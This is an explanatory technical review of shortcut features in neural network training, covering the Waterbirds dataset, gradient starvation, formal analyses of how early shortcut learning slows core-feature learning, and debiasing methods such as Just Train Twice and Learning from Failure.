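# Early exposure to shortcut features in neural network training: what it reveals and what it entrenches

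## Shortcut features, and why the order of training might matter

A shortcut feature (or spurious feature) is a pattern in the input that agrees with the correct label in most training examples but does not determine it. The core feature determines the label and still predicts it when the data change. A neural network that has learned the shortcut scores well on new data that resemble the training data, but fails on examples where the two features disagree. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists medical models that diagnosed pneumonia or dementia partly from hospital identifiers and image quality.

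Networks tend to pick up shortcuts early in training. Some researchers conclude that early exposure to the shortcut is useful, because the network's mistakes then show what needs correcting. Others conclude that whatever a network learns early is hard to remove later, or keeps better features from forming.

### The Waterbirds example

Much of the research uses an image dataset called Waterbirds. To make it, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. The bird is the core feature and the background is the shortcut. In the training set 95% of the birds of each type have the background one would expect. *Mind the GAP* (2024)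 gives the exact counts:

| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

A confirming example is a training example for which the shortcut gives the right label, and a counterexample is one for which it gives the wrong label. Waterbirds has 4,555 confirming examples and 240 counterexamples. The correlation strength, ρ, is the share of confirming examples, which is 0.95 for Waterbirds.

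Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image network, starting from weights learned on other pictures. After 300 passes through the data, it classified every training image correctly, including the counterexamples. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the worst of the four groups, was 60.0%. The average stays high because it weights each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that set, so even a 40% error rate on them lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

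In a shorter run of a single pass, worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the network was classifying by the background almost every time the bird and background conflicted. Further training raised the figure a great deal, but the network still misclassified 40% of the worst group in the test set while making no mistakes on the training set. Some of its progress on the 240 training counterexamples must therefore have come from memorising particular images. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% for Group DRO, a method that uses group labels to minimise the loss of the worst group, so the images themselves do not prevent high accuracy.

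### How a network comes to use a shortcut

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training repeats one small operation. The network labels a batch of examples, a loss function scores how wrong the labels are, and calculus gives the gradient, which is the direction in weight space that raises the loss fastest. Gradient descent then moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

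θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the weights, L is the loss and η is the step size. The loss doesn't separate features of the bird from features of the background, so detecting waves better lowers it, as does detecting webbed feet better.

Each input produces a pattern of activity across the network's units. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, call this pattern the representation. They define a feature as a property that some function can compute from the input, such as "the background is water". A feature is present in the network to the extent that the activity varies with it. Reliance means that the network's answers depend on the feature, which presence alone does not establish.

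In Waterbirds, the bird alone determines the label, so it is not obvious why a network should rely on the background at all. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines a spurious feature as one that carries information about the target during training that the core feature lacks, and carries none once the model is in use. The background does not quite fit this definition, because a network that recognised birds perfectly would gain nothing from it. Early in training, though, the network is far from recognising birds perfectly, and water is easier to recognise than a cormorant, so the background can still help.

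This is an instance of simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-trained networks to learn simple predictive patterns before complex ones. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) tested how much the difficulty of the shortcut matters. They stacked two small pictures into one image, with the core feature in the bottom half and a perfectly correlated shortcut in the top half. After training, all six networks scored close to 99% or better. The researchers then blanked out the top half. When the shortcut was harder to learn than the core feature, accuracy stayed above 98%. When the shortcut was easier, accuracy fell to about 50% in two of the three datasets and averaged 69% in the third, where it varied widely between runs. At least in this setup, a correlated shortcut did harm only when it was easier to learn than the core feature.

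The difference in difficulty also shows in the order of learning. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) uses a two-class version of coloured handwritten digits, where colour is the shortcut and the digit is the core feature. It reports that the network learned colour rapidly at the start and that the digit became dominant only later.

Ordinary training shuffles the examples. A curriculum is a planned order, or a planned change in the mixture, of training examples. A shortcut-first curriculum begins with mostly confirming examples, and a balanced-first curriculum begins with confirming examples and counterexamples in equal number. Order can make a difference because each step moves the point at which training computes the next gradient. Take two batches, A and B, with gradients g_A and g_B, and let H_A and H_B be the matrices that describe how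 those gradients change as the weights move. For small steps, training on A and then B ends at a different point from training on B and then A, and the difference is approximately

η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

The loss surface of a neural network has more than one valley, and *The Order Is The Message* (2026) points out that the order of the batches can decide which one the weights end up in. If the surface were a single bowl, the order would not affect where training finally settles. Swapping two batches makes a tiny difference, but a curriculum moves thousands of batches in the same direction.

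### Two opposed arguments

The argument for early exposure starts from the fact that training cannot correct a shortcut the network does not use. If the network ignores the background, the gradient from an image of a waterbird in a forest does nothing to weaken a link between forest and "landbird". Once the network has learned that link, the same image produces a large error. Under the usual classification loss, the gradient at the network's output is proportional to the probability the network assigned to the wrong answer. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) shows that the best policy for a network that has learned only the background is to trust it as often as it is right in the training data, which in Waterbirds means a probability of 0.95. Each confirming example then has a weight of 0.05 and each counterexample a weight of 0.95, nineteen times as much. Real training runs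 show the same split. In *Learning from Failure* (2020), the loss on confirming examples quickly dropped to zero, while the loss on counterexamples rose at first and began to fall only when the other loss was nearly zero. This suggests letting the shortcut form quickly and then introducing the examples that contradict it. *Curriculum Debiasing* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that such an order roughly doubled the speed of convergence on counterexamples and improved performance on shifted data by 8.0%, compared with standard methods that fine-tune only a small part of a model.

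However, what a network learns first also shapes what it learns next. A network that gets 95% of its answers right from the background has little loss left to reduce, so the pressure to learn about birds is weaker than it would have been without the shortcut. The units that detect the background also take up capacity, and Qiu and colleagues warn that a small network may then never learn the core feature. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, an essay on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), describes how features learned early can "screen off" the need for others that would do a similar job. A partly trained network's plasticity, its ability to learn something new, also tends to decline as training goes on. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) first trained small image networks on pictures with random labels, which taught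 them almost nothing useful. Even after a much longer second phase on the real task, these networks did worse at it than networks of the same size that had started on it. By then they had mostly forgotten the random labels. The gap nearly vanished in networks with ample spare capacity. Random labels are not a shortcut, so the result bears on early exposure only by analogy, but it does show that early training can do harm that remains after a network has mostly forgotten what it learned.

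### Four things that "irreversible" can mean

The two arguments conflict only if the effects of early exposure last. "Last" can mean several outcomes that need different measurements, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

**The predictions keep relying on the shortcut.** Accuracy on counterexamples measures this, as does worst-group accuracy where the groups are known. The test needs new images, because the fully trained network looked flawless on the Waterbirds training set. In a two-class task, accuracy far below 50% on counterexamples, such as the 6.7% after one pass, is a clear sign of reliance. A figure such as 60% is harder to interpret, because a group with 56 training images would be difficult even for a network that ignored backgrounds. Blanking out the shortcut, as Murali and colleagues did, helps to distinguish reliance on it from the difficulty of learning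 from so few images.

**The shortcut stays decodable after reliance falls.** To measure decodability, researchers freeze the network, record its internal activations and train a new linear classifier to read the feature from them. The data for this step should pair each bird type equally often with each background, or the classifier could score well on "background" by reading the bird. Qiu and colleagues measured decodability for shortcuts built from simple logical functions, where they could set ρ exactly. At ρ = 0.9 the shortcut stayed readable long after the network had learned the core feature, while at about 0.6 it faded. High decodability should be compared with a baseline, because Lampinen and colleagues could read one very simple feature with at least 98% accuracy from an untrained network. A feature that is readable but unused doesn't harm the current predictions, which is why retraining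 only the last layer can sometimes repair a network.

**The core feature is never learned.** Testing this requires using the linear classifier to look for the core feature, because poor accuracy on counterexamples doesn't show that the feature is absent. The network may encode the bird perfectly well and still give the background more weight. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) gives some reason to treat a missing core feature and a dominant shortcut as separate problems. In its experiments, the shallow layers contributed mostly to encoding the shortcut, and the deep layers mostly to forgetting the core feature. Whether the core feature is learned also depends on the training budget. With an unlimited supply of fresh examples, the networks of Qiu and colleagues learned it completely even at ρ = 0.99. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in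 the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved a more pessimistic result for a two-layer network when counterexamples become vanishingly rare. The network still depends on the shortcut after as many training steps as it would have needed to learn the core feature alone. The theorem doesn't cover training beyond that point.

**The final network differs according to the order.** This is called path dependence, meaning that the trained network's behaviour depends on the sequence of training events as well as on the total data and the objective. To measure it, researchers need runs that share the same examples, starting weights and settings, and differ only in order. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) included such runs for a small language model, along with others that differed only in starting weights. The influence of different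 kinds of text changed over training in much the same way in all of them, with slightly more deviation when the order changed. Many experiments that seem to test order are less strictly controlled. Harwani and Zheng compare final losses after an identical second phase, but their two groups of networks saw different data in the first phase, so the total data differed too. The final networks may also differ internally. Lampinen and colleagues found that features learned earlier took up more of the representation even when the networks behaved almost identically.

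Chance differences between runs also make it hard to compare training orders. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on one dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the final classifier and the random make-up of the batches. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test questions. On sentence pairs that swap subject and object, where counting shared words gives the wrong answer, scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Because chance alone can produce such a wide spread, comparing one shortcut-first run with one balanced-first run shows very little, and a credible comparison needs many runs of each.

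## How a shortcut learned first slows the core feature

Both arguments about early exposure depend on the gradient that reaches the core feature once a network has learned the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues derived a formula for this gradient and tested its consequences on artificial data, where, unlike in Waterbirds, they could set the difficulty of the shortcut and of the core feature separately.

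### A data set with adjustable difficulty

Each input is a string of n coordinates, each +1 or −1. The core feature is a function of c coordinates and gives the label. The shortcut is a function of s other coordinates, and the remaining coordinates are noise. With probability ρ, an example is a random string on which the two functions agree, and otherwise it is a random string on which they disagree.

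They used two families of functions, parities and staircases. A parity multiplies its coordinates together, so it equals +1 when an even number of them are −1. Flipping any one coordinate flips the answer, so knowing all but one of them is no better than knowing none. A staircase function takes the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …. Here knowing some of the coordinates does help, and a network can learn the short terms first and then the longer ones. Both kinds of function get harder to learn as the number of coordinates grows, but the difficulty grows exponentially for parities and only polynomially for staircases.

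In the main parity experiment, the shortcut used four coordinates and the core feature used ten, with ρ = 0.9. The network had two layers and 100 hidden neurons. It was trained on fresh examples at every step, so it could not memorise the counterexamples, whereas a network trained on Waterbirds can memorise the 240 in that dataset.

### Why the simpler feature gets ahead

A hidden neuron in this network outputs zero unless the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. At the first training step, the gradient on its weight for coordinate j depends on the average of (label × x_j) over the inputs that switch the neuron on. Suppose the label is the parity, or product, of k coordinates including x_j. Since x_j² = 1, multiplying the label by x_j cancels that coordinate and leaves a product of the other k − 1. The weight therefore receives a signal only if the neuron's on-off pattern correlates with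 that product. At the start, this pattern is roughly a majority vote over all n coordinates, which correlates only weakly with a product of many coordinates.

Write ξ_m for the correlation between the vote and a product of m coordinates. Its size shrinks like n^(−(m−1)/2). If x_j is a noise coordinate, multiplying by it lengthens the product to k + 1. Training can tell relevant coordinates from noise only by the gap between the two gradients, which for suitably initialised neurons has the size of

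shortcut: (ρ − ½)(ξ_{s−1} − ξ_{s+1})

core: ½(ξ_{c−1} − ξ_{c+1})

Each feature's initial gradient is proportional to its correlation strength, which at ρ = 0.9 is 0.4 for the shortcut and 0.5 for the core feature. The gradient also shrinks by a factor of order n for every two extra coordinates in the feature, so on long inputs a ten-coordinate core feature starts with a gradient smaller than that of a four-coordinate shortcut by a factor of order n³. If the two features were equally complex, the core feature would have the larger gradient at any ρ below 1. But on long inputs, a shortcut with only two fewer coordinates than the core feature can have the larger gradient even if it is not very reliable.

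### What the learned shortcut does to the core gradient

Suppose one part of the network has learned the shortcut as well as possible, and the rest still outputs roughly zero. The network converts its score h into a probability with φ(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)). Its best score for the shortcut's answer is then log(ρ/(1−ρ)), which gives a probability of exactly ρ. At ρ = 0.9, this score is 2.20.

As in the Waterbirds example, each example counts in proportion to the probability of the wrong answer, 1 − ρ for a confirming example and ρ for a counterexample. The core feature is right on both kinds, so their contributions to the core weights add up:

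ρ(1−ρ) + (1−ρ)ρ = 2ρ(1−ρ)

Before training, a network with no shortcut gives the wrong answer probability ½ on every example, so the total is ½. Once a network has learned the shortcut, the total is 2ρ(1−ρ), so the core gradient is 4ρ(1−ρ) times its size in the untrained network.

| ρ | Best shortcut score | Core gradient, relative to normal | Pull of one counterexample, relative to one confirming example |
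|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 96% | 1.5 times |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 64% | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 36% | 9 times |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 19% | 19 times |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 4% | 99 times |

The two right-hand columns correspond to the two sides of the dispute about early exposure, and both follow from the same pair of error probabilities. At ρ = 0.9, the core gradient loses almost two thirds of its size, but each counterexample contributes nine times as much to it as a confirming example, so the 10% minority supplies half of what remains. At ρ = 0.99, the minority is 1% of the data and still supplies half of the gradient, but the gradient has shrunk to 4% of its original size.

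The factor of nine arises mainly because the confirming examples almost stop contributing to the core gradient once the network learns the shortcut. With 1,000 examples at ρ = 0.9, the 900 confirming examples initially contribute 450 units of core gradient (half a unit each) and the 100 counterexamples contribute 50. After the network learns the shortcut, each group contributes 90. The counterexamples' contribution less than doubles, and it could never more than double because a probability cannot exceed 1. On an unchanged mixture of data, learning the shortcut first therefore reduces the total core gradient, in this case from 500 units to 180.

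If the mixture changes to 1,000 balanced examples, the same network would receive 500 × 0.1 + 500 × 0.9 = 500 units, the normal amount. In this calculation, the shortcut slows the core feature only until the switch from skewed to balanced data. The calculation leaves out the neurons that the shortcut has occupied and anything else that early training may have changed, so it is a best case for shortcut-first curricula.

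A shortcut does not weaken by itself because the pushes on its weights cancel. With the same numbers, the 900 confirming examples push the weights up with 900 × 0.1 = 90 units, and the 100 counterexamples push them down with 100 × 0.9 = 90. More data of the same kind will not shift the shortcut until the core feature grows, however confident the network's errors are.

Researchers already called the shrinking of the core gradient "gradient starvation", which is also the title of a 2021 paper by Pezeshki and colleagues. The paper's remedy, spectral decoupling (SD), adds a penalty on the square of the network's output. This discourages large scores, so the errors on confirming examples cannot shrink towards zero.

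### Measured learning times

To measure how much the shortcut slows learning, Qiu and colleagues counted the epochs until the network's answers had a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature on balanced data (97.5% accuracy). Each epoch was a block of 10,000 fresh examples. They repeated each setting 30 times and compared it with training at ρ = 0.5, where the shortcut carries no information.

Simpler shortcuts delayed the core feature more, though even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature caused some delay. The correlation strength ρ made little difference up to about 0.8, but learning time rose steeply above that. The formula roughly matches this pattern, since 4ρ(1−ρ) is still 0.84 at ρ = 0.7 but only 0.19 at ρ = 0.95. The researchers suggest two further causes: below some value of ρ, the shortcut's initial gradient is smaller than the core feature's, and at high ρ, the neurons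 that carry the shortcut are harder to unlearn through gradient descent.

A delay in learning the core feature matters little when examples are unlimited, but it can decide the result on a fixed data set. With 20,000 examples, many of the parity runs ended weakly correlated with the core feature, and the random starting weights strongly influenced which ones did. A network trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs showed a similar loss when each image had a picture of a truck or a car attached that agreed with the label 95% of the time. Its accuracy on balanced data was about 69%, compared with 85% for a network trained with an uninformative attachment. Telling trucks from cars is less trivial than recognising a colour, so a shortcut can do considerable harm without being extremely simple.

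In a version of this task where the network had to tell trucks from cars, networks pretrained on other images stayed largely insensitive to the shortcut, whatever its difficulty or correlation strength, while randomly initialized networks did not. This limits how far the 4ρ(1−ρ) formula applies to fine-tuning, because the formula assumes that the network has not yet learned anything about the core feature, and a pretrained network can often represent that feature before fine-tuning begins.

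The derivation also assumes that the network learns the shortcut first and the core feature afterwards. This is nearly true for parity functions. With staircase functions, the network learns both at once, so methods that look for counterexamples among its early errors can fail.

### Separate neurons for the two features

The formula treats the network as two parts, one for the shortcut and one for the core feature. The networks in the Boolean experiments split in roughly this way. Some neurons developed large weights on the shortcut coordinates early and kept them for the rest of training. The neurons that later learned the core feature had not taken part in this early growth. A four-layer network trained on staircases also split in two, with core neurons in one layer taking their input mainly from core neurons in the layer before.

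Qiu and colleagues explain why the shortcut neurons don't switch to the core feature. If each of a neuron's weights on shortcut coordinates is larger than all its weights on core coordinates combined, the core coordinates are too weak to affect whether the neuron is on or off. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, the gradient on its core weights then averages to exactly zero, so the neuron can't begin to learn the core feature. Only neurons that the shortcut doesn't dominate can learn it, which is why a small network may never do so.

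The evidence from image networks is weaker. For Waterbirds, the researchers retrained the last layer once to recognise the bird and once to recognise the background. The bird classifier relied on 135 neurons and the background classifier on 72, with only six in common. But two random selections of those sizes from the network's 1,622 active neurons would also share about six. The overlap is small enough that a new last layer can use one feature without much of the other, but it doesn't show that training actively keeps the features apart. The comparison also doesn't cover earlier layers.

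### How much of the shortcut remains

Once the core feature starts to grow, the pulls on the shortcut no longer cancel at the old value. Let γ_c be the core margin, the amount that the core part of the network adds to the score of the right answer. Let γ_s be the shortcut margin, which the shortcut part adds on confirming examples and subtracts on counterexamples. The average loss is

L = −ρ log φ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1−ρ) log φ(γ_c − γ_s)

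For a given core margin, the best shortcut margin is the one at which the two pulls are equal:

ρ φ(−γ_c − γ_s) = (1−ρ) φ(−γ_c + γ_s)

With γ_c = 0 this gives log(ρ/(1−ρ)) again. When γ_c is large, both values of φ are close to simple exponentials. The factor e^(−γ_c) then appears on both sides and drops out, which leaves e^(2γ_s) = ρ/(1−ρ), or

γ_s = ½ log(ρ/(1−ρ))

At ρ = 0.9, the best shortcut margin starts at 2.20 and falls to 1.57 when the core margin reaches 1, 1.28 when it reaches 2, and 1.11 when it reaches 5. It never drops below 1.10, half its starting value. The shortcut stays because it still lowers the loss a little on nine examples out of ten.

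The best shortcut margin never falls below the floor of 1.10 as the core margin grows, although Qiu and colleagues write that the optimum lies at an infinite core margin, where the shortcut margin tends to zero. If the core margin were infinite, the loss would be zero for any finite shortcut margin, so zero would be only one of many optimal values. The shortcut's share of the total score does tend to zero, because the core margin keeps growing and the shortcut margin doesn't. The paper's practical conclusion still holds, because training always stops at a finite core margin, where the best shortcut margin is positive.

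A network in this state can still classify counterexamples correctly. At ρ = 0.9 and a core margin of 5, its score on a counterexample is 5 − 1.11 = 3.89, which gives the right answer a probability of 98%. Accuracy on counterexamples therefore can't show whether the shortcut has gone. The shortcut also slows learning of the core feature less as the core margin grows. For large core margins, the core gradient is 2√(ρ(1−ρ)) times what it would be without the shortcut. At ρ = 0.9 this is 60%, up from 36% at the start, and at ρ = 0.99 it is 20%, up from 4%.

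The floor depends on the data mixture and disappears at ρ = 0.5, where the best shortcut margin is zero for every core margin. At ρ = 0.6 the floor is only 0.2, which is consistent with the finding that the shortcut's decodability faded at this ρ but stayed high at ρ = 0.9. The comparison is loose because the calculation is about the network's output, whereas decodability is measured from its internal activations.

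### A proof for a complete training run

The calculations so far give the gradient only at the first step and in a network assumed to have already learned the shortcut. In June 2026 LaBonte and Muthukumar published an analysis of a two-layer network from its random starting weights to the end of training, with both layers trained together.

The inputs are again strings of +1s and −1s, with d coordinates. The label is −x₁x₂, the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two coordinates, which is +1 when they differ. Neither coordinate alone helps predict the label. The third coordinate is the shortcut and equals the label with probability ρ. The remaining d − 3 are noise. Every training step uses a large batch of fresh examples and the logistic loss.

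Training goes through three stages. In the first, which is very brief, each neuron's weight on the shortcut coordinate comes to have the same sign as the neuron's output weight, a condition for its continued growth. In the second, the shortcut weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights grow by a similar factor per step, but each step also adds a fixed amount to both, and the bound on this amount is smaller for XOR by a factor of about √d. This difference puts the shortcut ahead, and nothing suppresses XOR yet. The second stage lasts on the order of log log d/η steps, where η is the step size. By its end, the network's answer on a typical input is the third coordinate.

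Suppression begins in the last stage, which takes up most of the run. Let γ̄ be the average shortcut margin. Each shortcut weight w_s changes by approximately

η w_s (ρ − φ(γ̄))

so growth slows as the margin rises and would stop at φ(γ̄) = ρ. That is the log(ρ/(1−ρ)) of the snapshot calculation, which here comes out of the training process itself. Meanwhile the bound on the growth of the XOR weights contains the factor e^(−γ̄), which gets smaller as the shortcut gets stronger.

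The theorem describes the network after about log(d)/η steps, which would be enough to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. (With larger starting weights, it covers a slightly shorter run.) By then, accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on confirming examples and at most d^(−C) on counterexamples, where C is a large constant, so when d is large the network gets nearly every counterexample wrong.

The theorem requires the share of counterexamples, 1 − ρ, to be much smaller than 1/log d, so counterexamples must become vanishingly rare as inputs get longer. This excludes any fixed ρ below 1. The update formula shows why the proof needs this condition. The shortcut margin climbs to about log log d during the run. If counterexamples are rare enough, that is still below the stopping point, log(ρ/(1−ρ)), so the shortcut keeps growing and suppresses XOR to the end. With a fixed ρ and sufficiently long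 inputs, the shortcut would reach its stopping point during the run, and the argument would fail. Only the last stage depends on this condition, and the shortcut's early dominance also holds at constant correlation strengths.

For a constant ρ, the evidence comes from simulations and a simplified calculation. With 100 coordinates, ten neurons and a large enough share of counterexamples, the shortcut weights first rose and then fell, and several neurons learned XOR at around step 500. These neurons had small shortcut weights, so the network's neurons again split into two groups, and the shortcut never disappeared completely.

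The calculation follows a single neuron that carries both features, with its shortcut weight already at the stopping point. Its XOR weight then grows exponentially at the rate

2ρ(1−ρ) log(ρ/(1−ρ))

and eventually overtakes the shortcut weight. The rate is 0.40 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.09 at ρ = 0.99, so the wait is roughly four times as long at the higher strength. The formula should not be stretched to weak shortcuts. It also gives a rate of zero at ρ = 0.5, where the shortcut is useless and can't slow anything, because the model sets the neuron's output weight equal to its shortcut weight. And a neuron that carries both features is not what the simulations produced. For constant ρ the eventual recovery of the core feature is plausible, and the experiments of Qiu and colleagues point the same way, but a proof for the whole network is still missing.

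### Linear models, where the shortcut can vanish or stay

The floor of half the original margin is a property of the logistic loss. If the loss is the squared error (1 − margin)², the same calculation gives a best shortcut margin of

γ_s = (2ρ − 1)(1 − γ_c)

At ρ = 0.9 this is 0.8 before the network has learned the core feature, 0.4 when the core margin is halfway to its target of 1, and zero when the margin reaches 1. The core gradient is still 4ρ(1−ρ) times its normal size, but now throughout training. The shortcut therefore slows the core feature equally under both losses at the start, but only the squared error removes the shortcut once the network has fully learned the core feature.

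In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues found that a linear classifier trained on squared error first learned a shortcut and later abandoned it. Their data form two clouds of points, and a single linear rule decides the labels in both. Most points in one cloud are positive and most in the other are negative, so the direction from one cloud to the other serves as a shortcut. In their illustration, it classifies 90% of the points correctly. The classifier picks up the shortcut in time 1/(η(v + Δ)) and settles on the true rule in time 1/(ηΔ), where η is the learning rate, v measures the separation of the clouds and Δ measures the spread within them. With v = 16 and Δ = 0.1, it learns the shortcut 161 times as fast as the true rule. The classifier lined up almost perfectly with the shortcut early in training and with the true rule later.

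When the clouds follow different rules, the group on which the classifier does better can change twice during training. The classifier first does better on the group that is larger and has more uniform labels, then on the group with more varied inputs, and finally on the group with the larger product of size and spread. Jain and colleagues saw the same reversals in a two-layer network trained to detect rotated digits. A measurement at a single point in training can therefore mislead about which feature or group will prevail.

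Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, also studied linear networks with squared error, but in their analysis the shortcut stays. They start from the neural tangent kernel, a function that describes how a training step on one example changes the output on another. In extremely wide networks, the kernel hardly changes during training. It splits what the network can learn into components, each with an eigenvalue κ. The error along a component shrinks as e^(−ηκt), so the network learns components with large eigenvalues faster. When data form clusters, the directions of the biggest clusters have the largest eigenvalues, and where a shortcut dominates the data, the biggest clusters are the confirming examples.

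More surprisingly, the big clusters keep extra influence after training has converged. If the cluster centres are perpendicular to one another, the final weight on the direction of a cluster has the size

πm/(σ² + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m the distance of its centre from the origin and σ² the average variance within clusters. Take m = 1 and σ² = 1. A cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and a cluster with 5% gets 0.05, about six times less. With σ² = 0.01 the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, and the advantage of size nearly disappears. The scatter within the clusters is what tilts the result. This probably also explains the difference from the vanishing shortcut of Jain and colleagues. In the two-margin formula for squared error the shortcut disappears only if the core margin reaches its target, and a linear network can't fit widely scattered clusters exactly.

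Lim and colleagues used their model to examine the SD penalty, which Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed to counter gradient starvation. With squared error, the penalty doesn't change the balance between features. With the logistic loss, the network approaches the squared-error solution as the penalty grows, and that solution still relies on the shortcut. So the tendency of the logistic loss to keep enlarging margins can't be the only cause of shortcut reliance.

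The researchers also tested the kernel account on real images with a pretrained ResNet-18. On Waterbirds and a set of celebrity portraits, labels based on the shortcut matched the fast components better than the true labels did. However, the researchers chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own predictions, so some of the agreement comes from that choice. The theory's predictions of learning speed also assume a fixed kernel, so they don't cover networks that develop new features during training, as the XOR network does.

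### Training examples as players in a game

The remaining account covers noise in training, which the other calculations mostly average out. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* treats each training example as a player with two strategies, updating the core subnetwork or updating the shortcut subnetwork. Each example's payoff is the drop in its own loss. The strategy with the higher payoff spreads to more examples, and occasionally an example switches at random. The model assumes that two separate subnetworks exist.

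Its main result is that, under the model's conditions, every example ends up pushing the shortcut subnetwork when gradient descent uses the whole training set at once, but the core subnetwork when it uses small random batches. The whole-set result seems to conflict with the gradient formula, in which the core feature keeps receiving some gradient even when training averages over all the data. Memorisation probably explains the difference. In the game model, the shortcut subnetwork can also fit the noise in individual examples, which lets it reduce the error on counterexamples without the core feature. The Boolean and XOR networks received fresh examples at every step, so they had nothing to memorise.

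The experimental support is modest. On coloured digits with ρ = 0.9, whole-set training gave 97.10% test accuracy and batches of 128 gave 98.06%. The test images had the same colour correlation as the training data, so a gap of about one percentage point is weak evidence of a difference in reliance on colour. Comparing the gradients that different examples produce gives more direct evidence. After whole-set training, the gradients still separated the examples by colour, whereas after small-batch training they did so by digit.

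The paper also remarks that a network that learns a lot about the shortcut early becomes very difficult to shift toward the core feature. This is a comment on the model, not a theorem, and the paper's simulations show that it depends on how noisy the data is. The simulations start with the shortcut subnetwork twenty times as strong as the core subnetwork. When the data contained little noise, the core subnetwork still overtook the shortcut subnetwork. With more noise, it grew but never caught up.

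## Using a biased model to find the counterexamples

Researchers often train two networks so that they can use one network's errors on counterexamples without slowing the final model's learning of the core feature. The first network is biased. It learns the shortcut, and its errors indicate which training examples contradict the shortcut. The final network then trains with extra weight on those examples. Unlike Group DRO, this approach doesn't require labeling the background of every training image.

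### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, described the simplest version, known as JTT:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop after T epochs (passes through the data).
2. Collect the training examples that this network misclassifies. These form the error set.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example from the error set λ times and every other example once.
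4. Train a new network on this set.

The early stop is necessary because a fully trained network classifies every training image correctly, which would leave the error set empty.

On Waterbirds, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3%. (The 72.6% for ordinary training is higher than the 60.0% of Sagawa and colleagues because Liu and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best worst-group accuracy on validation images.)

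The error set included many examples that were not counterexamples. The paper reports how over-represented each group was in the set, which is enough to estimate the counts. The last column below shows the resulting training mixture for λ = 50, a value chosen here only for illustration.

| Group | Share of original training set | Images in error set | Share of new training set |
|---|---|---|---|
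| Landbird on land | 73% | 4 | 21% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 69 | 20% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 49 | 14% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 136 | 44% |

The error set contained only about half of the 240 counterexamples, and more than half of its images were waterbirds on water, which are confirming examples. Liu and colleagues suspect that the biased network misclassified these because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images. Including them helped, since worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7% when the researchers removed them. When they instead replaced every image in the error set with a random one from the same group, accuracy hardly changed, at 86.0%. The benefit therefore came from the new proportions of the groups, and the particular images in the error set mattered little.

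### Training both networks together

*Learning from Failure* (LfF), published a year before JTT, trains the two networks side by side on the same batches. To keep the biased network biased, it replaces the usual loss, −log p, with generalised cross-entropy:

(1 − p^q)/q

Here p is the probability the network gives to the correct label, and q is a number between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the usual loss. For larger q, the gradient is the usual gradient multiplied by p^q, which shrinks the influence of examples that the network gets wrong.

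The extra factor raises the shortcut score at which the opposing pushes cancel, from log(ρ/(1−ρ)) to

log(ρ/(1−ρ)) / (1−q)

At ρ = 0.95 and q = 0.7, the balance point moves from 2.94 to 9.81, so a network that used only the shortcut would give the shortcut's answer a probability of more than 99.99% instead of 95%.

The final network uses the ordinary loss, but multiplies each example's loss by a relative-difficulty weight:

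W = L_biased / (L_biased + L_final)

L_biased and L_final are the two networks' ordinary losses on that example. Suppose the biased network gives the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.95. The final network starts by guessing and later gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on every example.

| Example | Stage | Biased network's loss | Final network's loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
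| Confirming | Early | 0.051 | 0.693 | 0.07 |
| Counterexample | Early | 2.996 | 0.693 | 0.81 |
| Confirming | Later | 0.051 | 0.105 | 0.33 |
| Counterexample | Later | 2.996 | 0.105 | 0.97 |

In a batch of 95 confirming examples and 5 counterexamples, the counterexamples have 38% of the total weight early on, falling to 13% later as the final network improves. The extra emphasis disappears if both networks learn the shortcut equally well, because their losses are then equal and every weight is ½. The method therefore depends on the biased network learning the shortcut faster than the final network, which is a further reason to amplify its bias.

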